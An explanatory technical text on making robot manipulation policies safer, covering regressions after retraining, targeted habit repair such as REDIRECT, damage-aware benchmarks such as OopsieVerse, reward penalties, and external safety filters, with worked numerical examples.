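Operators work for longer than the hours they spend controlling the robot, because they also have to pay attention while it is doing well. The snack-hanging runs in BEE lasted 30 to 60 seconds, so 70 practice runs took 35 to 70 minutes. The operator controlled the arm for 17% of that time but had to watch all of it.

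Automation mostly replaces this work with computing. In the litter task, collecting ordinary successful demonstrations took about 16 hours of human work and 72 hours of graphics-processor time, but they barely changed the share of goals met. Collecting RoboCoEvo's recoveries took half the processor time and no human work, though the AI agent processed 261 million tokens (pieces of text).

Reusing skills also saves teaching time. Rui and colleagues used ten new demonstrations to teach an arm to pick up a sponge, and it succeeded 5% of the time. When they started from a policy that had already learned to pick up cubes, the same ten demonstrations led to a 70% success rate.

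### Forgetting

Further training can also make the robot fail at things it used to do correctly. This is called a regression, and it happens because the same internal numbers control many behaviours, so an update that improves one can worsen another.

In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting on real robots. Policies trained separately on five one-armed tasks scored 86.9 out of 100 on average. A single policy averaged 31.4 after fine-tuning on the five tasks in turn, with 20 on the first task and 0 on the second. On five two-armed tasks, the single policy averaged 38.3, compared with 88.0 for the separately trained policies.

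Mixing in stored recordings of earlier tasks, called replay, raised both averages to 97.2. Zhu and colleagues found that storing 2% of the recordings was enough to keep scores on earlier tasks from falling on average, but with 0.2%, scores fell by about nine points. Scores on earlier tasks also fell, by 21 points, when only 5% of training batches came from the stored recordings.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that two large pretrained models forgot almost nothing on one set of simulated tasks when trained with replay. Without replay, their success rates on earlier tasks fell by about 70 and 75 percentage points. A few steps of fine-tuning could restore the lost skills, which suggests that the models still held much of the relevant knowledge. But a robot already back at work would still perform worse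 on those tasks until someone noticed the loss and fine-tuned the model again.

Replay may not preserve all of a model's earlier abilities. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model on robot recordings alone, and its score on a test of recognising objects in images fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would score about 50%, because the test asks yes-or-no questions, so a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, not necessarily that it could no longer recognise the objects. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary image questions did not prevent the decline in general visual ability.

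*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a more successful approach that prevents the action-producing part of the network from updating the part that learned from images and text, while training continues on both kinds of data. BEE avoids the problem by leaving the large model unchanged and training only the small network on top of it.

RoboCoEvo's equal mixture of old and new data is a sensible precaution, but all the versions compared in the litter task used it, so the comparison doesn't show how much it helped. The policy may also have got worse at one household task, setting mousetraps. Its success rate rose from 20% to 25% after the first round and fell to 18% after the second, although it met slightly more of the goals. With 40 runs per test, the fall was from ten successes to seven, which could easily be chance.

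None of these studies of forgetting tested whether a policy had lost a safe habit. A cup-carrying arm that practises only from starts near the laptop might spill more often from starts at the other end of the table, yet still deliver every cup. Engineers should therefore keep ordinary starts in the training mixture and count spills over the full range of starting positions after each round. Each count needs 299 runs without a spill to show that the spill rate is below 1%, so four rounds of extra training need at least 1,196 runs.

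## Repairing one bad habit without retraining the whole policy

*REDIRECT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a bad habit as a deviation that recurs in one short stretch of actions while the rest of the run follows the task. For example, a robot may carry a cup across a table correctly but tip it over when letting go.

A habit like this seems to need only a small repair. The arm already lifts, carries and lowers the cup correctly, so most of a full retraining would go toward relearning those movements. Engineers would also have to recheck everything the old policy could do, work that *Teach and Grow* (2026) calls the "retraining tax".

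Even a small repair can cause regressions. Training a robot arm to open its fingers more slowly might also make it fumble when it picks up a cup.

### Counting repairs and regressions

The success rate alone can hide this damage. To see it, engineers can run the old and new policies from the same starting positions and calculate two figures. The repair rate r is the share of the old policy's failures that become successes. The regression rate g is the share of its successes that become failures. If the old policy succeeded on a share s of runs, the new one succeeds on

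$$s_{\text{new}} = s\,(1-g) + (1-s)\,r$$

Suppose a repair fixes 80% of the bad runs (r) and spoils 5% of the good ones (g). If the arm tipped the cup in 300 of 1,000 deliveries before the repair, the repair fixes 240 of those and spoils 35 of the other 700, which leaves 95 tipped cups. If the arm tipped only 50, the repair fixes 40 and spoils about 48, so the arm tips slightly more cups than before. At these rates, the repair is worthwhile only if the habit ruins more than about 5.9% of runs.

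In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to adjust the actions of a frozen policy, then tested them on 18 simulated tasks the networks had not been trained on. Success rose mostly on tasks the policy rarely completed and fell mostly on tasks it already completed at least half the time. On one of the latter, placing wine on a cabinet, success fell from 55% to between 22% and 24% with two of the three versions. Halving the size of the adjustments reduced the damage with all three.

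Chance can also look like regression. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (Abbas and Seraj, 2026) reports a block-stacking policy that succeeded in 26 of 64 simulated runs, then in 23 when rerun from the same starts with nothing changed. Only six starts led to success both times. By the definitions above, the unchanged policy had a repair rate of 45% and a regression rate of 77%. Engineers therefore need to rerun the old policy too, to learn how many outcomes change by chance.

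### How REDIRECT finds and replaces the bad moment

REDIRECT repairs a policy that learned by imitation from a mixture of good and flawed recordings. Someone has labelled each whole recording as good or flawed, but nobody has marked where the flaw begins. The method has six steps:

1. In each flawed recording, a program lists the moments when the robot starts to move or reverses direction.
2. For each of these moments, it finds the 128 moments in the good recordings with the most similar positions and speeds. It narrows these to the four with the most similar camera images, then picks the one whose next movements are most typical of the four.
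3. It measures how much the next actions in the flawed recording differ from those in the good one.
4. It takes the moment at which this difference jumps the most as the start of the habit.
5. Around that moment, it keeps the observations from the flawed recording but replaces the actions with those from the good one.
6. It briefly trains the policy on these corrected examples and on ordinary good ones.

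Good recordings also differ from each other, so the fourth step needs a standard of comparison. If μ is the typical difference between good recordings and σ is its spread, a difference d has the score

$$z = \frac{d - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the scores in one flawed recording are 0.4 when the arm lifts the cup, 0.9 when it starts to lower it, 6.2 when it lets go and 7.0 when it pulls back. The program makes the correction when the arm lets go, because the score jumps most there, by 5.3. The score is highest when the arm pulls back, but the cup is already falling by then.

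The corrected examples pair the situations where the habit begins with the actions the policy should take. In simulation, they cover five frames on either side of the chosen moment, and each contains the next 50 actions. The program copies these actions in their original order from a single good recording, so they form one coherent movement.

The last step has to fix the habit without disturbing the rest. At each update, the program calculates two directions in which to change the network's internal numbers. The direction g_r comes from the good examples and g_e from the corrected ones. The program rescales g_e to 0.32 times the length of g_r, then removes any part of it that works against g_r:

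$$g = g_r + g_e - \frac{\min(0,\; g_e \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

Suppose a network has only two internal numbers, with g_r = (1, 0) and g_e = (−0.2, 0.25). The −0.2 in g_e would undo some of what the network learns from the good examples, so the program removes it and keeps the 0.25. The update is then (1, 0.25) instead of (0.8, 0.25).

The two directions conflicted in about 24% of updates. Removing the conflict does not guarantee that the policy keeps its good behaviour, because the training algorithm rescales the update again before applying it. Zhang and colleagues replayed the training and found that 9 of 2,250 final updates still worked against the good examples.

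### Results with 1% of the training

Zhang and colleagues tested REDIRECT on three simulated tasks, in which an arm picked up, pushed or stacked cubes. For each task, they trained a policy on 100 clean recordings and 30 flawed ones, in which the arm grasped, pushed or placed the cube 5 or 6 cm off target. The repair used 250 updates of 16 examples each, or 1% of the computation needed for full training. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds and tested each policy from 100 new starting positions.

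REDIRECT raised the flawed policy's average success rate from 68.2% to 90.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the clean recordings, with the same amount of computation, reached 73.7%, and full training on clean recordings alone reached 93.1%. REDIRECT therefore closed 89% of the gap between the flawed policy and the clean one.

The researchers also tried the method on a real robot arm with two policies, ACT (a fairly small imitation policy) and π0.5 (a large vision-language-action model). In one task, the arm had to put a yellow cup inside a red one. The flawed demonstrations of this task had an unstable release that could shake the cups or tip them over. In the other task, the arm had to fold a towel. The table shows the number of successes in 20 trials.

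| Task and policy | Before repair | Ordinary fine-tuning, same budget | REDIRECT | Full training on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, π0.5 | 2 | 2 | 17 | 19 |
| Cup, ACT | 5 | 9 | 18 | 20 |
| Towel, π0.5 | 2 | 5 | 15 | 16 |

With so few trials, the true success rates are uncertain. The 95% intervals are 64% to 95% for the 17 successes, 70% to 97% for the 18, and 53% to 89% for the 15. REDIRECT's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is too large to attribute to chance, but the trials can't show whether it matches full training.

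Ordinary fine-tuning also did much better when it ran longer. With four times as many updates, π0.5 succeeded on the cup task in 15 of 20 trials, which is not clearly different from REDIRECT's 17. The longer run took 55 minutes and REDIRECT took about 15 minutes, while full training took more than 15 hours. An engineer with an hour to spare might reasonably try ordinary fine-tuning first, since it is simpler.

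None of these times include testing. Each cup trial lasted up to 25 seconds, so the earlier test of 299 clean runs could take two hours. Repairing a policy takes less computation than fully retraining it, but the policy needs as much testing either way.

### Why the correction works

Zhang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method in simulation to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Success | Repair rate | Regression rate |
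|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.3% | 81.2% | 5.0% |
| Corrected examples only, no good ones | 39.0% | 33.4% | 58.6% |
| Both kinds, without rescaling or removing conflicts | 86.0% | 75.5% | 8.5% |
| Corrections placed at random moments | 81.3% | 59.6% | 9.7% |
| The matched good moments, with their own observations | 77.8% | 44.0% | 7.7% |
| Actions averaged over the four matches | 87.7% | 78.2% | 7.9% |

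Including the good examples in training matters most. Training on the correction alone made more than half of the previously successful runs fail, and the success rate fell well below that of the unrepaired policy. Adding the good examples raised the success rate to 86.0%. Rescaling and conflict removal together added about four more points, but conflict removal without rescaling gave 84.7%, slightly worse than using neither. With three seeds, differences this small are weak evidence.

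The observations matter too. Training the policy on the matched good moments as they were repaired only 44% of failures, while pairing the same kind of actions with observations from the flawed recordings repaired 81%. As with DAgger, the useful examples are those that start from a bad position.

The program's estimate of when the habit began was within five frames of the true start in 74% of flawed recordings. Finding this moment helped less than one might expect, since corrections at random moments still raised success to 81.3%. One possible reason is that each correction covers 50 actions, so a misplaced one may still overlap with the habit.

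Training the policy away from the flawed actions without supplying replacements did little. The resulting policy reached 70.2%, only two points above the unrepaired one. If a robot learns only not to tilt the cup to the left on release, it may tilt it to the right. On the real cup task with ACT, this training led to 6 successes in 20, compared with 5 before. It also changed the robot's actions by 11.2% after the release, compared with 4.9% around the habit itself.

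Suppression can work better when training also strengthens an alternative. In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied robots that close the gripper on empty air and then carry on as if they were holding something. They identified patterns of internal activity that accompany this habit and others that accompany success, then trained the policy to weaken the first and strengthen the second. The success rate rose by 22.1 percentage points on average, and the policies kept 89% of the behaviours that had worked before.

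### Where REDIRECT applies

REDIRECT corrects one fault per recording. If a demonstrator both brushed past the laptop and tipped the cup, the program would correct only the fault with the larger jump in score. But different recordings can contain different faults. In a cube-stacking test with ten flawed grasps, ten flawed transports and ten flawed placements, success rose from 63.3% to 81.0%. Full clean training reached 89.3%. The regression rate was 12.7%, well above the 5.0% in the main tests.

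Someone also has to know which recordings are flawed. This is easy if a cup falls over, but harder if the demonstrator took the short route past the laptop, because most of those recordings end without a spill. Anyone who can identify those recordings by their route could also delete them and retrain the policy, if time allows.

The good recordings must show the same task, with the same robot and controls, and include moments similar to the bad one. If every demonstrator tips the cup, the recordings contain no good release to copy. The method also does not change a reward that favours the habit, so later reinforcement learning on that reward could bring it back.

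### Repairing a policy with a model of the harm

SARP, an earlier method, uses a second network that predicts harm, and needs no flawed recordings. In *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024) first trained a simulated hospital robot to copy half an hour of human driving. They then let the robot wander for three hours and used the data to train this second network to predict collisions from the robot's distance sensors. The repair searches for the policy closest to the original for which the network predicts no collision at any recorded moment. A multiplier enforces this condition, as in constrained training.

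After the repair, the robot reached its goal in 98.1% of test runs, up from 68.7%. It kept at least 30 cm from obstacles at 97.8% of the measured moments, up from 74.4%. Two reinforcement learning methods with a similar amount of practice were mostly a little safer, keeping that distance at 97% to 99.8% of moments, but they reached the goal in only 72% to 78% of runs.

The repair depends on how accurately the second network predicts. When its accuracy was below 96%, the robot reached its goal in fewer than 90% of runs, although it still kept its distance more than 94% of the time. To stop a robot arm from tipping cups, engineers would need a model that predicts tipping, and the arm would probably have to tip some cups to provide the training data.

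Majd and colleagues also repaired the controller of a powered ankle prosthesis to limit pressure on the foot or sudden changes of angle. The repaired controller stayed within these limits in walking tests, but only one person took part. Although the repair was designed to stay close to the old policy, the controller's error in predicting the ankle's movement grew by 2% to 30%, depending on the version, in recorded situations that were already safe.

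### Practising where a rule was broken

Reinforcement learning allows a different kind of targeted repair. In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, Marzari, Donti and colleagues (2025) record the situation just before each rule violation, along with a small range of similar situations. Each new training episode starts from one of these with probability ε, and otherwise from an ordinary starting position. They reduce ε during training so that the policy does not specialise in unusual starts.

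Suppose a robot spills in 5% of ordinary runs but in half of the runs that start with a tilted cup. If half of the practice runs start with a tilted cup and the rest are ordinary, 27.5% of all practice runs will include a spill, and the policy will get far more experience of what to avoid. This helps only if the reward penalizes spills or a constraint limits them.

Marzari and colleagues added these restarts to PPO-Lagrangian, with 50 training runs per method. For a simulated one-legged hopper with a speed limit, the share of training steps that broke the constraint fell from 57% to 4%. For a wheeled robot avoiding obstacles it barely changed, from 46% to 44%, and for power grid control it rose from 44% to 59%. By the end of training, all the methods met their limits on the walking tasks, so the restarts mainly made training safer there, rather than the finished policy. Plain PPO-Lagrangian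 also earned more reward on those tasks. The method needs a simulator that can start from any chosen situation, and it is hard to recreate a situation such as a half-spilled cup on a real robot.

### Training on the images that disturb the policy most

Something irrelevant in the camera image, such as a shadow, can trigger a bad movement. D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, look for these triggers by showing a policy an original image and a version of it with different lighting, colours or background objects. The correct action is the same for both, so a large difference between the policy's two actions reveals a weakness. They then select a small set of altered images that cause large errors of different kinds, pair them with the original correct actions, and fine-tune the policy on these pairs and the clean recordings.

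In a simulated task where one arm hands a cube to another, the original policy succeeded in 96% of clean runs but only 30% of runs with altered images. Repairing it with 20 randomly chosen examples raised success with altered images to 56% but lowered success in clean runs to 80%. Using 20 selected examples instead raised success with altered images to 96% without reducing success in clean runs. Using the 20 examples with the largest errors raised it to 74%, probably because many of them showed the same weakness.

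The repair only partly carried over to new kinds of change. With colours, shadows and objects that the method had not used, the policy succeeded 57% of the time after training on the selected examples, compared with 90% after training on 500 random ones. Giving the altered images too much weight in training also tended to harm normal behaviour. All these tests were in simulation, and the altered images were outside the range of the original training. In a fixed environment, the method would be useful mainly for conditions that occur in normal use but are rare in the recordings, such as low evening sun on the table.

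### Editing the network directly

In November 2026, several groups had AI models edit a robot policy's weights without further training. Coelho and Solowjow (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, used an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5. In the robot policy π0.5, the agent found units that were almost never active and rewired two of them for each repair. The rewired units switch on when the robot gets stuck and add a corrective movement, such as lowering a gripper that hovers above a bell. Each repair changes about 6,000 of the model's 3.35 billion weights.

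In simulation, the bell edit fixed 29 of 38 failures and broke 1 of 262 successes. When the researchers reversed the edit, the gripper hovered more often than it had before the edit, which is good evidence that the edit works as intended. An edit for putting objects into a basket fixed 121 of 163 failures but broke 37 of 342 successes, or nearly 11%. Two of the five attempted repairs brought no significant improvement.

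Abbas and Seraj suggest editing a policy when an input can be found that makes it do the right thing, and training it when none can. Their policy dropped a cube too early when told to put "the cube then the banana in the bowl", but usually succeeded with a clearer wording. They copied the internal effect of the clearer wording into the network, and success with the original instruction rose from 27 to 106 of 128 runs, with only two regressions. Editing did not help on other tasks where the policy lacked the necessary skill.

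An edit to a network's weights affects only the cases in which the network uses those weights. In *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026) had GPT-6 Astra change the stored representations of 65 words or word fragments that a robot policy misinterpreted. Among the 335 test instructions that contained them, the edit fixed 48 failures and caused 4. Outcomes did not change for the 430 instructions that contained none of them, because the network looks up only the words in the instruction. This method can't confine a repair to the moment when an arm releases a cup, because the instruction stays the same for the whole delivery.

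## Remedies compared on the same household tasks

Most remedies are hard to compare because researchers tested them on different robots and tasks and often counted only completed tasks. *OopsieVerse*, which a team at the University of Texas at Austin released in June 2026, tests several remedies using the same measure of damage. It extends two existing household simulators to model damage and supplies 32 tasks, such as shelving a cereal box among glass bottles or pouring water near a laptop.

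### How an object loses health

The robot and every object start with a health of 100 and lose health when damaged. The program tracks the health of each rigid part separately, and an object's health is that of its most damaged part.

To calculate mechanical damage, the program takes the contact forces on a part at each time step. It splits each force into a component along the part's acceleration and a component at right angles to it, then adds up the sizes of each kind to get F∥ and F⊥. F∥ is large when something hits the part, and F⊥ when something squeezes it or presses it against a surface. The health lost in that step is

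$$d = \Lambda \max\big(0,\; \alpha F_{\parallel} + \beta F_{\perp} - E\big)$$

α and β are the part's sensitivity to each kind of force, E is the load it can bear, and Λ is the health it loses for each unit of load above E. A wineglass has α = 1, β = 0.5, E = 15 and Λ = 100. If F∥ is 14 and F⊥ is 4, the load is 16, one unit above E, so the glass loses all its health. A coffee cup has E = 150 and Λ = 1, so a load of 160 reduces its health by only 10.

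Heat and liquid cause damage the same way. The robot loses 1 health per step for each degree above 40. A laptop can touch 20 simulated particles of liquid without damage and loses 5 health per step for each further particle, so 25 particles ruin it in four steps. Only one of the two simulators models heat and liquid, so tasks in the other measure only mechanical damage.

### An off-the-shelf policy

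To see how much damage an existing policy does, the researchers tested GR00T, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, without fine-tuning it for the tasks.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a microwave door | 92% | 4% | 33.6 |
| Opening a single door | 92% | 32% | 50.7 |
| Turning on a microwave | 92% | 12% | 41.5 |
| Turning on a stove | 88% | 8% | 0.2 |
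| Igniting wood | 60% | 0% | 8.0 |
| Picking up a scrubber | 28% | 8% | 85.0 |
| Moving an object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29.3 |
| Attaching a camera to a tripod | 8% | 4% | 71.3 |

The paper reports 30 runs per task, but GR00T's 92% rate for opening the microwave door would then be 27.6 runs. Every rate is a multiple of 4%, which fits 25 runs. If there were 25 runs, GR00T opened the door in 23 of them and avoided damage in one.

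The stove's average health of 0.2 also looks wrong. Two undamaged runs out of 25 would alone bring the average to 8 out of 100, so 0.2 is probably a fraction of 1, equivalent to about 22 out of 100.

Damage matters in failed runs as well as successful ones. GR00T did no damage in the runs where it moved an object into the microwave, but the average health across all runs was only 29, so the failed runs averaged about 12. Checking only the successful runs would have made the policy look harmless on this task.

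Larger tests confirm that policies often complete tasks unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added limits on force, tilt and the movement of objects not involved in the task to existing simulated tasks. Each of nine policies made 900 runs in simulated kitchens, and 38% to 56% of successful runs, depending on the policy, broke at least one limit. Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the model first trained on 100,000 hours of recordings, completed the most tasks (81.9%) but ranked sixth of the nine for safety.

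Some tasks may be hard to complete without breaking a limit. When turning on a microwave, even the best-behaved policy broke a limit in 57% of its successful runs. When moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every policy broke a limit in all of its successful runs. Fan and colleagues note that these results do not prove the violations are unavoidable. Still, it makes sense to check the task and the limit before blaming the policy. GR00T's poor score with the microwave button may have a similar explanation.

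### Cleaner demonstrations

For the first remedies, operators steered a simulated arm through five tasks and recorded 360 demonstrations. In half of these, they saw only the video. In the other half, they also saw a live health bar for each object, and damaged objects could turn red on the screen, so they could notice, for example, that a wine bottle had fallen behind the furniture, out of the camera's view.

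*OopsieVerse* then compared policies trained on five selections of these recordings:

1. all of them;
2. only those made with the health display;
3. only those made without it;
4. all except the episodes in which any object's health fell below 95;
5. all except the moments followed within eight steps by a loss of more than 5 health.

Policies trained on all the recordings, or only on those made without the health display, usually finished their tasks but often did damage. With the policy trained on all of them, the arm wiped the countertop in every test run but kept every object's health above 95 in only 35% of runs. The health display and both filters substantially increased safe completion across the five tasks, with little loss in overall completion.

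The display prevents bad demonstrations, but it can't help with existing recordings. Removing whole episodes can help with those, though this also discards good data. If an operator wipes most of a counter gently and then presses too hard, the entire recording is lost.

Removing moments keeps more data but may leave in the decision that led to the harm. Suppose the arm turns towards the laptop on step 1 and spills on step 10. A filter that looks eight steps ahead removes the steps just before the spill but keeps the turn.

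All damage filters also miss risky behaviour that happened to cause no damage. In the earlier example, where 30 of 100 recordings take the short route past the laptop, removing the few that end in a spill lowers the policy's spill rate only from 1.57% to about 1.52%. The filters in *OopsieVerse* probably worked better because careless movements there often did damage.

Engineers could get round this by replaying each recording 60 times in a simulator, with small disturbances, and discarding it if any replay ended in a spill. That would remove 95% of the short-route recordings but also 6% of the long-route ones. A policy trained to copy the rest would spill on about 0.2% of deliveries, still twice the designers' limit.

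A policy trained only on safe demonstrations can still behave unsafely. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 8,000 simulated demonstrations, all of which completed the task without breaking a safety rule. The rate of safe completion rose from near zero to between 7.5% and 29.8%. But the robot still broke a rule in 21% to 42% of the runs where it touched a relevant object, and more demonstrations of the same kind did not eliminate these violations. One model, SmolVLA, broke rules in 37.3% of all runs after fine-tuning, up from 16.8%, because it attempted far more of the tasks.

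*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) came to a similar conclusion with 19,700 collision-free demonstrations. More varied demonstrations made the policies safer but did not eliminate unsafe movements. Compounding errors are a likely reason why the problem persisted in both studies.

Unsafe runs can also help training if the policy learns to avoid them. Fan and colleagues collected 1,600 runs from a trained policy and formed 607 pairs of runs that began in the same state. Both runs in a pair completed the task, but only one was safe. Training the policy to prefer the safe run raised its safety rate from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three seeds, while completion fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

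### A damage penalty in three kinds of training

*OopsieVerse* also subtracts damage from the reward at each step:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} - w\,\big(d_t^{\text{mechanical}} + d_t^{\text{thermal}} + d_t^{\text{fluid}}\big)$$

The penalty weight w works as it does for spills, but the same formula covers every object whose damage the simulator tracks. The researchers tried it with three kinds of reinforcement learning.

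| Training | Task | Safe completion without the penalty | Safe completion with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a frozen policy | Shelving a cereal box | 13% | 33% |
| Fine-tuning a policy | Moving a glass of water | 20% | 100% |
| Training from scratch | Placing a plate | almost 0% | over 80% |

In the first experiment, a frozen policy turned noise into movements, and a second network learned which noise to give it. This leaves the original policy intact, but the second network can only select from movements the policy can already produce.

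The second policy had learned from 25 safe and 25 unsafe demonstrations. It always delivered the glass, but did so safely in only 20% of runs, below the 50% expected if it had copied the mixture faithfully. Fine-tuning with the penalty made every test run safe. The policy received the positions of the gripper and the glass but not of the objects that water could damage, so it had to learn a path that was safe for their usual positions. This is reasonable in a fixed environment, but the path may no longer be safe if those objects are moved.

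The plate experiment closely resembles the example of the cup and laptop. The arm began with the plate above the counter and earned more reward the closer the plate was to its target. Without the penalty it learned to drop the plate, which is the quickest way down. With a penalty weight of 2, it learned to put the plate down gently.

These results can't be used to rank the three kinds of training because the tasks, the starting policies and the amount of practice all differed. Practice ranged from 30,000 steps for the glass to 520,000 for the cereal box. Steering had the smallest gain, but shelving a box among bottles may be harder than moving a glass.

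The samples are also small. The rates for steering are consistent with 4 and 10 safe completions in 30 runs. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight. If the perfect score for the glass also comes from 30 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

### From the simulator to a real arm

The researchers moved two pairs of imitation policies to a real Franka arm, one pair for shelving the cereal box and one for pouring water. In each pair, one policy learned from recordings made without the health display, and the other from the collection with the damaging episodes removed. Each policy had ten trials.

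| Result over both tasks | Without health display | Damaging episodes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Completed safely | 1 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Behaved unsafely | 15 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Unsafe behaviour fell from 75% of trials to 15%. The 95% intervals, 53% to 89% and 5% to 36%, do not overlap, so this is good evidence of an improvement even with so few trials. According to the *OopsieVerse* project page, the safer policy poured farther from the laptop. It made room on the shelf by pushing a box of crackers instead of the glass bottles.

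The cause of the improvement is less clear. The filtered collection also included recordings made with the health display, so the better policy may have benefited from both remedies. According to the project page, however, the baseline was trained on all the data. If that is right, the improvement came entirely from the filter.

In tests on the real arm, people judged safety by watching for harm such as a toppled bottle, water on the laptop or unsafe contact. They had no equivalent of the simulator's health score, so they could have missed a hard knock that left no mark.

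### What the damage score leaves out

The researchers set the damage parameters for each object by hand, and some of the values look odd. A beer bottle can bear a load of 15, the same as a wineglass, but a wine bottle can bear 50. The policy's safety score depends on these values. Fan and colleagues multiplied their own limits by factors of 0.5 to 2.5 and found that the policies' ranking mostly stayed the same, though halving the force limits changed it considerably. A damage score is therefore better for comparing two policies than for predicting how much a robot will break.

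The score also covers only what someone has chosen to track. It has no settings for people, and its published settings for liquid damage list only the robot, a camera and a laptop, so a soaked book would keep its full health.

Other harms don't damage any object. *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) checks rules about the order of events. For example, a gripper that has touched raw food must be sanitised before it touches a clean bowl. If the gripper contaminated the bowl, the bowl's health would stay at 100, but a person who ate from it could fall ill. Other rules forbid putting a second plate into an occupied microwave and letting go of an object before it is fully inside a cabinet. Engineers could add penalties for breaking such rules, but they would first have to think of each rule.

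### Choosing a remedy

The table below compares the main remedies. Every one of them also requires new safety tests, which can take longer than the training.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | What it requires | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting hyperparameters | Training stopped at a poor solution | A reward that already favours safe behaviour | A training run for each setting | The search selects an unsafe policy with a high return |
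| Penalty for harm | The reward leaves out the harm | A way to detect the harm | Retraining and choosing a weight | The robot stands still, or damages something the penalty doesn't cover |
| Constraint on harm | The reward leaves out the harm | A detector and an acceptable limit | Retraining, often with several seeds | The multiplier swings, or the policy uses up all the harm it is allowed |
| Human labels or comparisons | The reward leaves out a harm that is hard to define | People who recognise the harm | Many judgements | People overlook risky runs that end well |
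| Health display for operators | Bad moments in demonstrations | A live measure of damage | New recordings | Operators see only the damage it measures |
| Filtering demonstrations | Bad moments in demonstrations | A damage score for each recording | Lost data and retraining | Lucky risky runs stay in |
| Practising difficult situations | A poor solution, or small errors that grow | A reward that counts harm, and somewhere safe to fail | Simulator time or broken objects | The robot forgets other skills |
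| Human corrections | Small errors that grow | A person who watches the robot | Hours of attention | The person doesn't step in until harm looks imminent |
| Repairing one habit | One bad moment in demonstrations | Good recordings of the same moment | Little computation | Runs that used to succeed now fail |
| Editing the network | A narrow fault in a policy that has the right skill | Access to its internal numbers | Finding the right edit | The edit has no effect or breaks something else |
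| Better sensors or slower movement | The robot cannot perceive what matters | New hardware or a lower speed | Money or time | The policy ignores what it now perceives |

Which remedy to try first depends on both how long it takes and how likely it is to work. Suppose a penalty takes three days to try and has a 60% chance of working, while a search over hyperparameters takes ten days and has a 10% chance. Trying the penalty first takes 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 days on average, and trying the search first takes 10 + 0.9 × 3 = 12.7. Diagnosing the cause may take only an afternoon, and it can change these probabilities greatly. For example, if the safe behaviour already has the higher return, a missing penalty probably isn't the cause.

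A sensible order is therefore:

1. Check whether the robot's sensors distinguish the safe situation from the harmful one. If they don't, add a sensor or slow the robot down, because no amount of training can supply the missing information.
2. If the policy learned from a reward, compare the returns of the safe and unsafe behaviour. If the unsafe one scores higher, correct the reward or add a constraint before any further training. A constraint is the easier choice when the designers know what rate of harm they would accept but not what each harm should cost.
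3. If the safe behaviour already scores higher, try new seeds and settings, or start practice runs near the point where things go wrong.
4. If the policy learned from demonstrations, look for the harm in the recordings and remove it. When full retraining would take too long and the fault is brief, a local repair such as REDIRECT, the method that Zhang and colleagues devised, may be enough.
5. If the recordings are clean, collect corrections in the states that the policy reaches through its own mistakes.

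Undesired behaviour can have several causes at once, particularly in a policy that learned by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. In that case, it is usually best to fix the reward first, because later training on a faulty reward could undo the other repairs.

### Limits outside the policy

Engineers can also restrict the robot after the policy has chosen an action. The simplest restriction is a speed limit in the motor controller. A moving arm's energy grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy available in a collision to a quarter, whatever the arm hits. A force limit caps how hard the arm can press, and an emergency stop halts it.

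These measures are best in place during training as well. A limit added afterwards changes how the robot's body responds to commands, so the policy runs under different conditions from those it was trained in.

A filter is more selective. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, describe one that works alongside a frozen vision-language-action model. At every step, it looks for the permitted action closest to the one the policy chose:

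$$\min_a\; \lVert a - a_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-c)\,h(x_t)$$

Here h is the margin between the gripper and an obstacle, and c is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the margin is 20 cm and c is 0.25. The margin after the next step must be at least 15 cm, so if the policy tries to move 8 cm closer, the filter allows only 5 cm. The step after that can reduce the margin to 11.25 cm. The gripper can keep getting closer in smaller and smaller steps, but it should not touch the obstacle. If no action is permitted, the robot makes an emergency stop.

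The filter also has to let the robot touch the object it is meant to pick up. Park and colleagues found that part of the model's internal activity shows which object the robot is reaching for. Their filter exempts that object and treats all others as obstacles. In simulated tasks with a stationary obstacle, it reduced the share of runs with a collision from 82% to 27% on average and raised the share completed safely from 16% to 57%. On the longest tasks, however, the robot completed fewer runs with the filter than without it.

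The argument for relying on such measures is that they do not depend on the policy being right. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for separating safety from the AI model's decisions, with zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. Engineers can test a brake once and keep it each time they retrain the policy. If the policy and the safety layer fail independently, their failure rates also multiply. For example, if a policy attempts a dangerous movement in 5% of runs and a filter misses 10% of those movements, the robot does harm in 0.5% of runs.

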